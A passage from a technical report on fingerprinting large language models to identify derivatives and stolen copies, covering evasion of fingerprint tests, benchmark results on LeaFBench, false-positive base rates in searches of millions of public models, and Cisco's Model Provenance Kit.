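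AWM matched Qwen2.5-Coder to its parent even though the further training took nearly three times as much computing as training a new model on Llama 2's scale. Someone copying a model to save money would not train it this much. But the comparison is not quite fair, because it leaves out data, staff and failed attempts, and a modifier who starts from a strong model should end up with a better model than one trained from scratch.

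Most developers who continue training on this scale want the resulting model for its own sake. Llemma's developers paid for mathematical ability, and any weakening of the fingerprint added no expense. A company that already plans to spend $66,000 on specialising a copied model can hope, at no extra cost, that the match will fade. Whether it does depends on the examiner's method, since training on this scale has defeated HuRef but not AWM. How much a developer would have to spend to defeat AWM or the matching test is unknown. The effect of a much higher learning rate is also unknown. It would change the weights faster but might make the model lose some of what it had learned.

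Distilling a model into new random weights is certain to remove the match, because the student inherits no weights. In the table, distillation takes a third more compute than ordinary training on the same number of tokens, because the teacher must also process each token, using about two operations per weight. The student might need fewer tokens, particularly if the developer accepts a weaker model. The student does not count as a derivative, so proving that a thief distilled a stolen model requires evidence other than the student's weights.

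One published method tries to follow a model through distillation. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), the adversary fine-tunes a stolen model and then distils it into a student with a different structure. The method linked 76% of such students to the stolen model when the student reached a test accuracy of 65.43%. It missed about one student in four, although the paper calls this almost perfect detection. A positive result has to come from what the student learned, so it means something different from a weight match.

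### Secret prompts and unknown adversaries

The attacks on LLMPrint and the attention fingerprint both worked best when the adversary knew the exact prompts, so owners have good reason to keep them private and replace any that leak. New attention prompts require only 60 more sentence pairs and another run of both models, and a new set for LLMPrint costs $180. But an examiner who queries a service shows the prompts to its operator, and LLMPrint requires sending each one 100 times, which makes them easy to notice.

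Keeping the prompts secret also makes the evidence harder to check. The accused developer has to see the prompts to repeat the test, and an accuser who chose them alone could have picked ones that favour the accusation. If the suspect model's weights are public, both sides can draw new prompts at random, which prevents the accuser from choosing them. They should be drawn after the model's release, so that the developer cannot have trained the released version to evade them.

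Methods that use only weights have no secret prompts, and their formulas are public, so a modifier can run them on a disguised copy before releasing it. They are secure only if changing the measured quantity damages the model or costs too much. They also require access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, assume that the examiner receives temporary access to both models during an investigation. A modifier who offers the copy only as a service can refuse that access. Refusing takes no computing and does not weaken the model, and it prevents the use of every method in the weight and activation groups until someone compels disclosure.

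An examiner with access to the weights can combine tests that rely on different properties. Training with low-rank adapters hardly changes a model's weights, so a copy trained this way to evade a prompt-based test should still be easy to recognise by comparing weights. A modifier could train such a copy and rearrange its weights for a few hundred dollars, but would still have to defeat GhostSpec or the robust matching test. There seems to be no published experiment in which one adversary tried to evade several kinds of test at once.

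Combining tests also increases the risk of false accusations. If an examiner reports descent whenever any of three tests is positive, and each test wrongly flags 1% of independent models, the combined false positive rate can reach 3%. Requiring two positive results would reduce that rate, but someone modifying a model to evade identification would then need to defeat only two of the tests.

The evidence on deliberate evasion comes mostly from developers testing their own methods. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports that its method, TrFP, withstands adaptive attacks. Such results cover only the attacks that the developers thought of and had the resources to run. HuRef's resistance to rearranged weights, for example, failed against changes that Zhu and colleagues later devised. An adversary with more time than a method's developers could find other attacks that work,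 and would have no reason to publish them.

A modifier who publishes the weights can check a disguised copy only against tests that exist at the time of release, but anyone who keeps the file can apply later ones, as Ruichong Zhang did with Huawei's Pangu weights. The operator of a closed service can avoid this by replacing the model when a new test appears.

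## How many errors would a search through millions of models make?

A developer with no particular suspect can only find derivatives by comparing the reference model with every model on a public host. Nearly all of those models are unrelated to it, so even a small false positive rate would produce many false matches.

### Eight methods on one benchmark

LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, tests eight methods on the same 149 models, which come from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. Thirteen base and instruction-tuned models serve as references, and pairing each with all 149 models gives 1,937 pairs. The benchmark's 13 categories are the unmodified base models, six ways of changing the weights, and six changes to how a model runs, such as hidden instructions or retrieved documents.

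Only 65 of the 149 have different weights. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models run with different settings, which don't affect a method that reads weights. Such a method has 845 distinct pairs to compare, 123 within a family and 722 between families. The published rates fit these counts, since 99.2% is 122 of 123 and 94.3% is 116 of 123.

| Method | Compares | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Time for four models |
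|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation profile | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% | 44 seconds |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% | 50 seconds |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% | 44 seconds |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% | 110 seconds |
| TRAP | Outputs | 0.712 | 22.7% | 3 hours |
| Model Equality Testing | Outputs | 0.654 | 35.6% | 75 seconds |
| LLMmap | Outputs | 0.632 | 25.3% | 78 seconds |
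| SEF | Outputs | 0.581 | 28.2% | 19 minutes |

SEF is a simple baseline that averages numerical summaries of a model's answers. Gradient is an adaptation of TensorGuard that leaves out the number of weights. Gradient's modest result supports the suspicion that much of TensorGuard's original success came from differences in architecture.

The next table breaks the results down by modification. The first number in each cell is the AUC. The second is a partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to 5% and is scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

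| Method | Instruction tuning | Other fine-tuning | Low-rank adapters | Quantization | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| HuRef | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| REEF | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.74 |
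| Gradient | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.76 |
| TRAP | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.55 |
| LLMmap | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.50 |
| SEF | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.53 |

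HuRef's partial AUCs imply that six of its seven misses involved fine-tuned models and one involved a merge. The merge must be dot-v2.7, the TinyLlama blend that other methods also failed to link. The other six misses probably came from comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two Qwen2.5-Coder models with two reference models each, since long continued training had already caused HuRef to miss models of this kind.

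Shao and colleagues attribute the ranking to how directly each method measures the weights. Independently trained models have very different weights, but their activations and gradients can look alike on the same inputs. Outputs reflect the weights even less directly and are partly random. Base models are especially hard to recognise from outputs because their answers vary more. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reference model, TRAP had an AUC of 0.585 for the base version and 0.828 for the instruction-tuned one. Changing how a model runs impaired recognition less than changing its weights, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.77 for the four output methods.

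The profile ranked first on LeaFBench, but it gave high scores to unrelated models in other tests, and LeaFBench has no independent model built to a copied design, as OpenLLaMA was. Plain accuracy is also misleading on this benchmark because most pairs are unrelated. A program that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 85% of the time, more often than Gradient (81%), TRAP (82%) and LLMmap (84%).

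### The base rate

In a real search, the share of related models is far smaller than in LeaFBench. If a host has N models and R of them are derivatives, a test with detection rate d and false positive rate f flags

dR + f(N − R)

models, of which only the first term is correct. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models in 2025. Suppose that 200 of 2 million derive from the reference model and that the test detects 95% of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags about 20,190 models, and 190 of these are derivatives. Someone checking the list would find one real derivative in every 106 flagged models.

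| False positive rate | False matches | Correct matches | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,998 | 190 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 190 | 9% |
| 0.0095% | 190 | 190 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 190 | 90% |

For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate must therefore be about 1 in 10,500. To establish this rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to find no false matches in roughly 31,500 independent comparisons of unrelated models.

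No published test of a method that reads weights comes close to that number of unrelated pairs. LeaFBench's 722 are less than a fortieth of it. TrFP, the activation method, made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, but a method with a true false positive rate of 0.44% would do the same one time in 20, and that rate would mean about 8,900 false matches in a search through 2 million models. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of 2.8%. Nikolić and colleagues' Bench-B has 383 derivatives and 57 candidate parents, which give about 21,400 wrong combinations. With 1,000 prompts, their output test reported 17 of these as correct, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the search would produce about 1,600 false matches.

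These pairs are also not independent, because the seven families in LeaFBench can be paired in only 21 ways. A tester could in principle reach 31,500 pairs with 252 base models known to be independent, although pairs that share a model would still not be fully independent.

For the same reason, false matches in a search would come in clusters. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models. If a test wrongly matched the reference model to a widely used Qwen model, it would probably match many of that model's derivatives too. One search might therefore produce almost no false matches and another tens of thousands. An examiner can limit the work by grouping the flagged models by family and checking one from each group first.

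The base rate also depends on which model the examiner is looking for. There were 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). About 5% of them would be Qwen derivatives. If one test could look for the whole family with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, 84% of its matches would be correct. At those rates, a small developer searching for three derivatives of its leaked model would get about 10,000 false matches for each correct one.

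A second test on the flagged models would reduce the number of false matches. If it also has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 180 derivatives and 200 false matches remain. But two tests that both compare weights could easily be wrong about the same models. The permutation test of Zhu and colleagues is useful here because its false positive rate is mathematically proven, so the examiner can set a limit of one in a billion without a large test set.

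### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026 the network equipment company Cisco released a free tool for such searches, the Model Provenance Kit. It compares a suspect model with about 150 base models from more than 45 families to identify where it came from. An owner looking for derivatives of one model would have to run the tool on every suspect.

The tool begins with each model's configuration file, which lists properties such as the number of layers and the width of the matrices. If these do not settle the matter, it calculates five scores from the weights:

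- Embedding anchor similarity takes the vectors of selected tokens, calculates the cosine between every two of them within each model, and correlates the two resulting tables.
- Embedding norm distribution compares histograms of the lengths of the token vectors.
- The norm layer fingerprint is the cosine between the two models' normalisation weights.
- The layer energy profile correlates the size of the weights from layer to layer, much like the standard-deviation profile.
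- Weight-value cosine compares corresponding layers. Cisco's announcement describes it as a direct comparison of weights, but the software's documentation describes a comparison of statistics for each layer.

The final weight score is a weighted average of the five scores. If the tool cannot compute one, for example because the models differ in depth, the others get more weight. Embedding anchor similarity withstands reordering and rotation of the shared coordinates, but the norm layer fingerprint is high even for many unrelated models. The average leaves out vocabulary similarity because independent developers often use the same tokenizer.

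Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 98.1% and a detection rate of 94.6% at a threshold of 0.70. Four pairs were wrong, and these percentages imply three missed derivatives and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in architecture, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers. That explains missed derivatives but not a false match. (Cisco counts formal distillation as descent, even if the student starts from its own random weights.)

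One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8%, which would produce about 36,000 false matches in a search of 2 million models. The true rate could be as high as 8%. Cisco also used a 111-pair benchmark to weight the five scores, according to the documentation for its *Model Provenance Kit*. If the published accuracy was measured on the same pairs, it is probably too optimistic for new models.

The configuration stage is a more serious problem. Cisco says in its announcement that two models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related", but also warns that a configuration file cannot reveal whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. According to the documentation, an architecture match alone sets the final score and produces the verdict "Confirmed Match", regardless of the weights. The two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained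 from different random weights would presumably get this verdict, although neither contains any of the other's weights.

Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2. The two models' configuration files presumably differ in some detail, so the kit went on to compare their weights. If an independent developer reproduced another model's architecture exactly, the kit would not make that comparison and could mistake one model for the other.

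In later work at Cisco, *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by using only the weight score. They state that neither a shared architecture nor statistical similarity establishes descent by itself. For each of 22 Nvidia Nemotron models openly built from Qwen weights, they found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. On average, 20.9% of these neighbours were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the catalogue. That is about three Qwen models among the 15, where picking at random would give about two, so the weight score alone gives an examiner only a rough lead. Some of the other neighbours may be Nemotron models also built from Qwen, which would make the method look weaker than it is.

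### What a search needs in practice

Downloading 2 million models of 15 GB each would transfer 30 million GB. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool avoids most of this by requesting only the parts of each file it samples. Each fingerprint takes up about 1.5 MB, so 2 million of them would need 3,000 GB, which fits on a single large disk. At two minutes per model, 100 connections would finish in four weeks. At the rate implied by theCUBE Research's figures, the host would add about 2,500 models a day in the meantime, and four connections could keep up with those.

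A computer can search for derivatives of one reference model by comparing its fingerprint with every stored one. At GhostSpec's speed of 0.24 seconds per comparison, 2 million comparisons take five and a half days. Mapping the relationships among all 2 million models would mean comparing 2 trillion pairs, which would take 15,000 years at that speed, so it requires an index. *ModelLakeFishing* (2026), a paper on retrieval from collections of a million models, cites a common type that links each entry to a few similar ones. A search starts at one entry and keeps moving to whichever linked entry is closest to the target, so it examines only a small part of the collection.

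Most fingerprints do not fit such an index because it needs lists of equal length and a simple measure of distance. AWM has to match the coordinates of two models before it can compare them, and GhostSpec has to align their layers. One solution is a coarse fingerprint for the index and an accurate test for the models it finds. Random projection, a standard technique, could provide the coarse one. For a list of sampled weights wᵢ, the examiner computes k sums

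sⱼ = Σ gⱼᵢwᵢ

where each gⱼᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen at random once and then used for every model. The cosine between two models' lists of sums approximates the cosine between their weights, with a typical error of 1/√k. With 1,000 sums the error is about 0.03, and the fingerprints of 2 million models take up only 8 GB. The largest chance value among 2 million unrelated models would be around 0.16, so a fine-tuned copy with a cosine above 0.9 would stand out clearly. This works only for models of the same shape whose units are in the original order, so it would miss deliberately rearranged copies.

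Indexing models by their outputs would give a rougher shortlist. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a search of 33 candidates for the starting models of five distilled DeepSeek-R1 students. The correct model ranked first in one case and second in the other four, behind a related model from the same developer.

Developers name their matrices differently, so a tool has to translate the names into common roles before it can compare models. It also has to reverse the conversion of GGUF files and handle changes in depth and size. When two models have different numbers of layers, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool replaces the layer-by-layer scores with the average for unrelated models, so that missing evidence does not count as a match. Cisco's tool sorts models into four size groups and searches only the group a model belongs to and the neighbouring ones, so it would miss a model pruned from more than 40 billion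 weights to fewer than 10 billion.

The search program has to treat adapters separately, because their files contain nothing to compare with the reference model. It can read the base model's name from the adapter's settings, if the uploader stated it truthfully. Otherwise it can find which base models the adapter's matrices fit, add the adapter to each, and check whether the result still predicts text well. A wrong base model of the right shape should give poor predictions, but this test requires running the models.

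### Searching for a secret model

The owner of an unreleased model may want to find leaked copies without revealing the weights. The simplest way is to download the fingerprints of public models and compare them with the unreleased model's fingerprint on the owner's computers, which reveals nothing about the model to anyone else. If someone else runs the search, the owner must share a fingerprint, and many fingerprints contain weights. Each fingerprint in Bin Adil and Aamir's database includes values sampled from the model's matrices, although they write that the database stores no weights. Cisco's fingerprint files on Hugging Face include vectors from the normalisation layers.

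Singular values, standard-deviation profiles and random sums reveal much less. A thousand sums cannot determine 7 billion weights, because countless sets of weights give the same sums. These fingerprints could still reveal the model's shape, and a thief could use them to check whether a disguised copy still matches. There seems to be no published study of how much a fingerprint reveals about a secret model.

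### Larger models than the tests cover

The models in LeaFBench are all conventional, with at most 14 billion weights. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists a mixture-of-experts model with 952 billion weights among the notable releases of June and July 2026. That is 68 times as many as the largest model in LeaFBench, and the file would take up about 1,900 GB at 16 bits per weight.

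Some changes in architecture already require new versions of the methods. HuRef assumes that every query head has its own key and value heads. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, several query heads share a key head and a value head, so Shao and colleagues had to duplicate the shared heads to use HuRef. In a mixture-of-experts model, a modifier can also shuffle the experts in a block if they reorder the router's rows to match. With 256 experts per block, an examiner might have to compare 65,536 pairs of experts for each block before matching the units inside them. Methods that use only the attention matrices avoid this, but they leave out the experts, which contain most of the weights.

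Shao and colleagues expect a further problem in systems that combine several models, where the other models may dilute the fingerprint of a stolen one. They count mixtures of experts among these systems, but developers usually train all the experts together as parts of one model. Dilution is more likely when someone combines experts from different sources.

Large models may be easier to recognise in other respects. Random similarities between weights shrink as matrices grow, and few people can afford to train such a model long enough to change its weights substantially. Most derivatives will probably be quantized or lightly fine-tuned copies, which weight comparisons identify well. But there is little direct evidence that derivatives of large models are easier to recognise. Ruichong Zhang compared two very large mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, but they were unrelated,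 so the comparison did not test whether his method recognises derivatives of that size.

False positive rates will also be hard to measure, because few organisations train such models from scratch. Twenty independent models would give 190 pairs, and even if a method made no errors on them, its actual false positive rate could still be 1.6%.
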